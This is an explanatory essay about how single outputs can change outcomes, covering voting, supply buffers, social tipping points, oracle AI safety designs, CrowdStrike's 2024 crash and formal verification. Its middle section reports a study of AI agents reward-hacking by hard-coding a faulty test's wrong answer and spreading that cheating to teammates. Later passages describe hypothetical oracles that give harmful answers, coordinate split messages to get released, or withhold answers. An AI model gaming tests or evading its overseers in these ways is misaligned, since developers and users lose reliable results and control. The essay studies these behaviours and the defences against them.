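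One vote can decide a US presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and its electoral votes are needed to win. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance of both, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

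These chances are tiny, but the stakes are large. If the better candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off, S is $30 billion. An average vote for that candidate is then worth $500 more than not voting, and a vote in New Mexico is worth $3,000 more.

*The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) made a similar estimate for Pennsylvania. In Nate Silver's forecasting model, an extra percentage point there, or about 68,000 votes, raised Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency by about 2 percentage points. Dividing 68,000 by 0.02 gives 3.4 million, so each extra vote had about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of changing the outcome. Persuading a Trump voter to switch would count double, because it would also take a vote away from Trump.

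Neyman pointed out that a narrow margin in past elections doesn't give the odds that a swing-state vote will matter, because the votes have to be in the right states and nobody knows beforehand which ones those are. Some people had put the odds at one in 100,000 because fewer than 100,000 votes had separated the candidates in several recent elections. Based on a leading forecast in 2016, the best states to work in seemed to be New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the result.

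A week before the 2024 election, Neyman's estimate for Pennsylvania had risen to about 1 in a million, because the race was still close and the state looked likely to be decisive. With 99 percent of the votes counted, Trump led there by about 129,000. One more vote for Harris would not have changed the result, but that doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

### Budolfson's buffers

Several philosophers have applied the same reasoning to shopping. Shelly Kagan argued that if every Tth chicken sold makes the industry produce T more, each purchase has a 1 in T chance of causing T chickens to suffer, so on average it causes one to suffer. Budolfson (2018) replies in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the chance is often nowhere near 1 in T, because real supply chains have buffers.

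In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One sale could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but a buyer who knows the sales history knows this almost certainly won't happen. The table assumes that monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500.

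| Average monthly sales | Chance that one more sale triggers the larger print run | Extra shirts printed per sale, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | about 1 in 80 billion | less than a ten-millionth |
| 17,000 | about 1 in 9,300 | 0.5 |
| 18,000 | about 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't establish the one-unit rule. The rule depends on not knowing how far away the threshold is, and knowing the buffer's size tells us that. But the table shows that the rule can also underestimate a sale's effect, since a sale near the threshold is worth several shirts.

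Whether buffers protect real chicken farms is an empirical question, and McMullen and Halteman argue in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that they mostly don't. Some buffers act as ordinary thresholds, as when a warehouse restocks only once it is nearly empty. Other waste stays the same whatever people buy, so shoppers can't use it to tell how close the next order is. A shopper almost never knows how near the shop or its suppliers are to changing an order, unlike a voter in a one-sided state, who can read the polls. McMullen and Halteman add that competition and thin profit margins keep buffers small. This is a good reply for an ordinary shopper, although it doesn't help with Richard's T-shirts.

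A group can also face a buffer. *When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 blog post, asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to get through the buffers that Budolfson describes. It argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to the whole group.

A well-informed sender has more leverage than a shopper. If an AI system could read Richard's sales ledger and saw that sales had reached exactly 18,000 on the last evening of the month, it would know that answering yes to one more customer would lead to 5,000 extra shirts.

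### One person in a crowd

When people react to each other, one person's choice can change how many others act. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still riot but nobody would join, so the riot would end with one participant instead of 100. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, so someone surveying the two crowds would find almost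 no difference between them.

In the original crowd, raising any one person's threshold by one cuts the riot short. If that person's threshold was k, only k people riot, so raising the threshold of someone chosen at random prevents an average of 50.5 people from rioting. In the second crowd, lowering one threshold from 2 to 1 sets off the full riot, but only two of the 100 people have a threshold of 2. Lowering a random person's threshold by one therefore adds only about two rioters on average.

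The same arithmetic could apply to households on the flood plain that leave once enough of their neighbours have left. A forecast that persuades one household to leave might lead the whole street to follow or have no further effect, and we couldn't tell which from the average threshold. But real crowds rarely have such evenly spaced thresholds, and when several people with the same threshold join at once, a cascade can continue even if nobody has the next threshold up.

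### How many people it takes to change a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested for a threshold. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a pictured face. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up 15 to 35 percent of the group and always proposed the same alternative name.

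In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25 percent of the group, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up 25 percent or more, most of the others switched. Where the minority was 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others switched.

In one pair of groups, the successful minority was larger than the unsuccessful one by a single person. This suggests that the extra person made the difference but doesn't prove it, because the groups had different members and chance also affects who meets whom. In the researchers' simulations of small groups over short periods, the threshold could fall anywhere from 20 to 30 percent.

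Given that uncertainty, we can estimate how many converts one more activist adds on average. Suppose a group has 18 uncommitted members, and the number of activists needed to convert them is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7. Adding a sixth activist then has a one in three chance of converting all 18, which is six converts on average. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent isn't a universal figure. Their subjects could earn money by agreeing and had no attachment to the old name, and people who cared about a custom might resist for longer.

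In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with 24 copies of a language model in place of people. Each copy remembered its last five encounters and didn't know it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models tested came to agree on one, three of them within 15 rounds.

With only two letters, each choice was a single bit. The models showed no preference at first but developed one by the third encounter. In one case, after two failures to match, a model chose M 85 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Repeated interaction amplified this difference until the population usually settled on the same "strong" letter.

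Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the other letter. A large enough minority converted the whole population, while a smaller one left it using a mixture. Overturning the strong letter took a larger minority than overturning the weak one, so a threshold measured for one convention may be misleading for another.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

AI agents now often work in teams and read each other's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether this lets cheating spread, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it. The instructions forbade cheating, but an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

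Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, where an automatic checker had labelled each entry "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The first accepted cheat in the file had the most influence. It raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. With three accepted cheats, the rates were 94 and 68 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the model.

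The label on a cheat is itself an output bit, and Vaid measured its effect by changing the label but not the code. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the pass-through probability of that reversal is 0.28 in size. If 15 teammates read the file and don't influence each other, the reversal prevents about four cheats.

But most agents still copied the cheat after the reversal, which suggests that the code itself had a large influence. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat and the reviewer's verdict still cheated. The reviewer's correct rejections did not undo the effect of showing agents a method that passed the test.

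Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents cheated 44 percent of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2 percent otherwise.

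The planted cheater probably didn't cause all of this. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from zero to 14 percent.

Warnings reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents posted messages saying that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached only 12 percent. In small teams, the same short warning was much less effective once the team's record had tipped toward cheating. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the checker had already accepted it.

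The change lasted only under some conditions. Some agents saw an accepted cheat, then started a new problem in the same conversation with an empty file. They cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39 percent compared with 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

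## Limiting the stakes of an answer

The low-bandwidth Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017 can only choose from a list of answers that people have vetted in advance. Its safety comes from the vetting. A list of two answers is safer than a long one mainly because people can think through both answers.

If the list is too long to read, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could get the oracle released, and allowing only shorter messages. Both methods check whether an answer could help the oracle escape. "Evacuate" and "stay" would both pass, since neither would free a flood-forecasting system, but 40 people at the hospital could die if the system answers "stay" and the river floods.

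The design must also limit the oracle's reward to a single episode, the period from one question to the scoring of its answer. For example, a user might ask which company's shares will do best over the next week. A week later, the oracle receives a score of 1 if its pick came first, 0 if it came last, and a value in between otherwise. An oracle that optimizes only this score gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for a later one. But this limits only what the oracle optimizes for, and the effects of an answer can continue long after the episode ends.

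A commenter on *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition for good questions to ask an oracle, described a case where the oracle could still have an incentive to give a harmful answer. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear, and one of the listed courses of action would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the top score after taking over, the oracle will recommend a different course. Each course might look harmless to the people vetting the list.

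Armstrong wrote that the safety of these designs "comes at a price", because users can't ask whatever they like or discuss what a question means. For instance, someone choosing among a million research projects could fund both the oracle's pick and a random project for a year, then reward the oracle if its pick did better. This requires a second grant, and it also requires vetting, because a malicious oracle could pick the most harmful of the million projects.

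### When the answer changes the outcome

To avoid answers that bring about their own outcome, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. A share tip fails this condition if investors buy the share because of the tip.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. If the predictor reports 90 percent, the patient gets the care and the true chance of dying falls to 20 percent. If it reports 20 percent, the patient does not get the care and the true chance is 90 percent.

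No report can be accurate, but a report of exactly 70 percent comes closest. That figure isn't above the threshold, so the patient gets no extra care, and it is only 20 points too low. A predictor that maximised its accuracy would therefore cause the most deaths. It would do so through a single bit, because the staff only check whether the figure is above 70 percent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, avoids this by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. An automatic system hides a small random share of the answers, waits for the outcomes and scores the oracle only on the hidden answers. In the intensive care unit, this oracle would output 90 percent, and the patient would get the care unless the answer was hidden. Hiding one answer in a thousand would therefore cause 0.7 more deaths per thousand patients of this type.

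The staff could instead ask for two predictions, one with the extra care and one without. A single predictor could then improve its score by falsely reporting that the care raises the risk of death. The staff would withhold the care, and the outcome would be easier to predict because a 90 percent risk is closer to certainty than a 20 percent risk. Hudson proves that scoring two or more predictors against each other removes this incentive. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so making the outcome more predictable helps them all equally and improves no one's score. The basic proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities, and Hudson's experiments use a toy environment. The method also requires the predictors to output several probabilities instead of one bit.

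### The worst-answer test

An average can't be larger than the largest value in it. So, whatever rule a system uses to choose its answers:

expected loss ≤ largest loss that any permitted answer can cause in any situation

This suggests checking, before asking a question, whether each answer on the list would have a tolerable result if it were wrong or if the system had chosen it with ill intent.

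The test has to consider each answer in the situation where it does the most harm, because a hostile system can wait for that situation. Suppose the hospital director always obeys the forecast and the chance of a flood is one half. A yes leads to 2 deaths, while a no leads to 40 in a flood and none otherwise. A broken forecaster that always says no would cause an average of 20 deaths a night. A hostile one that could predict floods perfectly could say no before floods and yes on dry nights, causing an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 2 = 21 deaths. The hospital fails the test because a no can lead to 40 deaths.

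The test is very cautious. It ignores how unlikely a bad answer may be, so it would rule out many forecasts that do more good than harm. It makes most sense when nobody can estimate how reliable the system is. When a decision fails the test, the user can often still use the system by changing what happens after the dangerous answer.

### A software update that passed its check

CrowdStrike, a security company, has a program called a sensor on its customers' computers to watch for attacks. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new kinds of attack, and an automatic validator passes or blocks each file before it goes out. On 19 July 2024, the validator passed a faulty file. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

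Applying the worst-answer test to this decision doesn't require knowing what the fault was. If the validator wrongly blocks a file, customers miss one new detection until an engineer investigates, which is tolerable. Wrongly passing a file is not tolerable, because the file goes straight to customers' computers, where the sensor runs deep enough inside Windows to crash the whole machine.

Someone who applied the test a day earlier might still have got this wrong, because the test depends on the user's idea of the worst case. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the files contain configuration data, not code, and that CrowdStrike had designed the sensor to handle problematic files gracefully. On that understanding, the worst result of a wrong pass would have been some missed attacks or false alarms.

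CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had crashed. Ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

Before the crash, CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. It did not do this for the attack files, which were meant to respond quickly to new threats. After the crash, it began releasing those in stages too. Each file now goes to a small group of computers and then to larger groups. CrowdStrike waits at each stage to collect data, and can roll the file back if there is a problem.

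To see how much staging can help, suppose that a bad file crashes every computer it reaches, up to 8.5 million, and that monitoring has a 1 percent chance of missing the crashes at each stage.

| Release plan | Computers crashed if monitoring works | Average number crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |
| 1,000 computers, then everyone | 1,000 | about 86,000 |
| 1,000 computers, then 100,000, then everyone | 1,000 | about 2,800 |

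The three-stage plan delays the new protection for most customers by 12 hours, because there is a six-hour wait after each of the first two stages. The figures are also correct only if monitoring failures are independent, and a fault that appears only after the waits would get through every stage. A validator that can only pass or block files can't create such a fault, but it can let through one that somebody else has planted.

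### Confirmation and caps

Staging lowers the stakes S, while independent confirmation lowers the pass-through probability q because a single answer is no longer enough to decide the action. Suppose the hospital director keeps the patients in place only if both the forecaster and a backup forecaster say no. The backup is right 90 percent of the time whether or not there is a flood, and its errors are independent of the main forecaster's answers. The chance of a flood is again one half.

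| Main forecaster | Average deaths a night if the director obeys it alone | Average deaths a night if staying needs the backup's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hostile and always wrong | 21 | 3.9 |

Evacuating every night would cause 2 deaths. Confirmation makes a good forecaster slightly less useful, because the backup sometimes causes an unnecessary evacuation, but it prevents most of the harm from a hostile forecaster. It also lowers the trust the director needs in the forecaster from 95 to 68 percent.

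Unlike the satellites and radars that exposed NORAD's false warnings, CrowdStrike's checks all missed the same problem. The company had reason to trust its file because a stress test in March had succeeded, the validator had approved the file, and four earlier files of the same type had worked. But files of this type could refer to 21 inputs, and the sensor supplied only 20. The tests and the earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input and crashed.

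Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. It describes the situation using ρ, the largest difference a single output can make, and k, the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The damage before a correction is at most about ρ × k, so capping the effect of each output limits that damage.

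For example, a company might let an AI system approve payments of up to $10,000 each. If the system approves 200 a day and auditors check them once a week, the company can lose at most $14 million (a week's 1,400 payments × $10,000) before the auditors see a problem. Daily audits would reduce this to $2 million, and also lowering the cap to $1,000 would reduce it to $200,000. But the auditors would have to work every day, and staff would have to approve every payment above $1,000.

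Christiano argues that when the stakes are low, retraining on new decisions keeps the total loss, relative to a well-behaved system, small. In the simplest mathematical setting, this loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions cause twice the loss. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The proof also requires a way to recognise bad decisions. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what the system is doing, the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces".

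### How single bits add up

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The user asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but together they form one of 1,024 longer messages that nobody has vetted. If the user can't check one half without the other, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both of them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and scoring each half before asking for the next.

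Vetting every possible sequence of answers soon becomes impossible as the number of questions grows. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sequences, which would take 17 hours to vet at one minute each. Thirty questions have about a billion, which would take about 2,000 years.

A user can also deliberately get around a yes/no limit by asking the oracle to think of a program and then asking whether its first bit is 1, whether its second bit is 1, and so on. A program of 1,000 bytes takes 8,000 questions, which is about 22 years at one question a night but just over two hours at one a second. The number of answers therefore needs a limit, as well as their length. Checking each answer before asking the next question doesn't work, because nobody can tell whether a single bit of an unfinished program is right.

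If an oracle can decline to answer, silence needs the same vetting as a yes or a no. The hospital could decide in advance to evacuate if the oracle is silent, just as it would after a yes. Silence would then add no new outcome on any one night, but it would give the oracle another way to cause an unnecessary evacuation.

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer suggests comparing several oracles to guard against one that picks which questions to answer. Users can then catch an oracle that withholds an answer another one finds. This takes more resources, and it fails if every sufficiently capable oracle independently withholds the same answers.

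### What a formal guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing safety on mathematical guarantees instead of tests and human judgement. The approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't. The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model".

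A verifier can check some rules without a world model. For example, it can prove that a program outputs only yes or no by examining the program. To prove that no patient will die because of the program's answers, it also needs a world model that describes the hospital, the river and the director. Calculating a probability of harm from the 2^k bound also requires a world model.

CrowdStrike's validator shows that a check can apply its model correctly and still give the wrong answer when the model doesn't match the real system. The validator compared each file with a definition that listed 21 inputs, and the July file was valid by that definition. A formal proof based on the same definition would have led to the same result.

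Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include every effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. If people's behaviour is too hard to predict, the model can include a range of behaviour, and the verifier must then prove safety for all of it. This makes the guarantee more reliable but harder to obtain. For example, if the model includes the possibility that the director ignores a yes, no proof about the forecaster alone can show that the patients will get out before a flood.

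A small chance of error in the model accumulates over many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the model behind a nightly forecast has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each night, a perfect proof covering one year gives a bound of 0.999^365, or about 69 percent.

One objection is that the world may be too complex or chaotic to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. Their second argument is less convincing for short answers, because a wrong "no" can lead to 40 deaths without any complicated plan. The AI might also have an accurate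 model even if the people checking it don't.

Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches assume much less than others. The payment cap works even if no one can predict what the AI will approve, as long as the AI can't get around the cap.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for AI agents that learn world models with measurable errors, so that the agents can detect and correct departures from their specifications. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. Errors can also come from the observations that go into the model, or from how a system evaluates or carries out its plans.

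Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system is running. A self-driving car, for instance, could switch to a simpler backup system when conditions no longer match its model. CrowdStrike added a similar check after the July 2024 crash, and its sensor now compares the number of inputs available with the number expected. Such a monitor can check only the assumptions its designers have identified, and CrowdStrike's engineers hadn't identified the one about the number of inputs before the crash.
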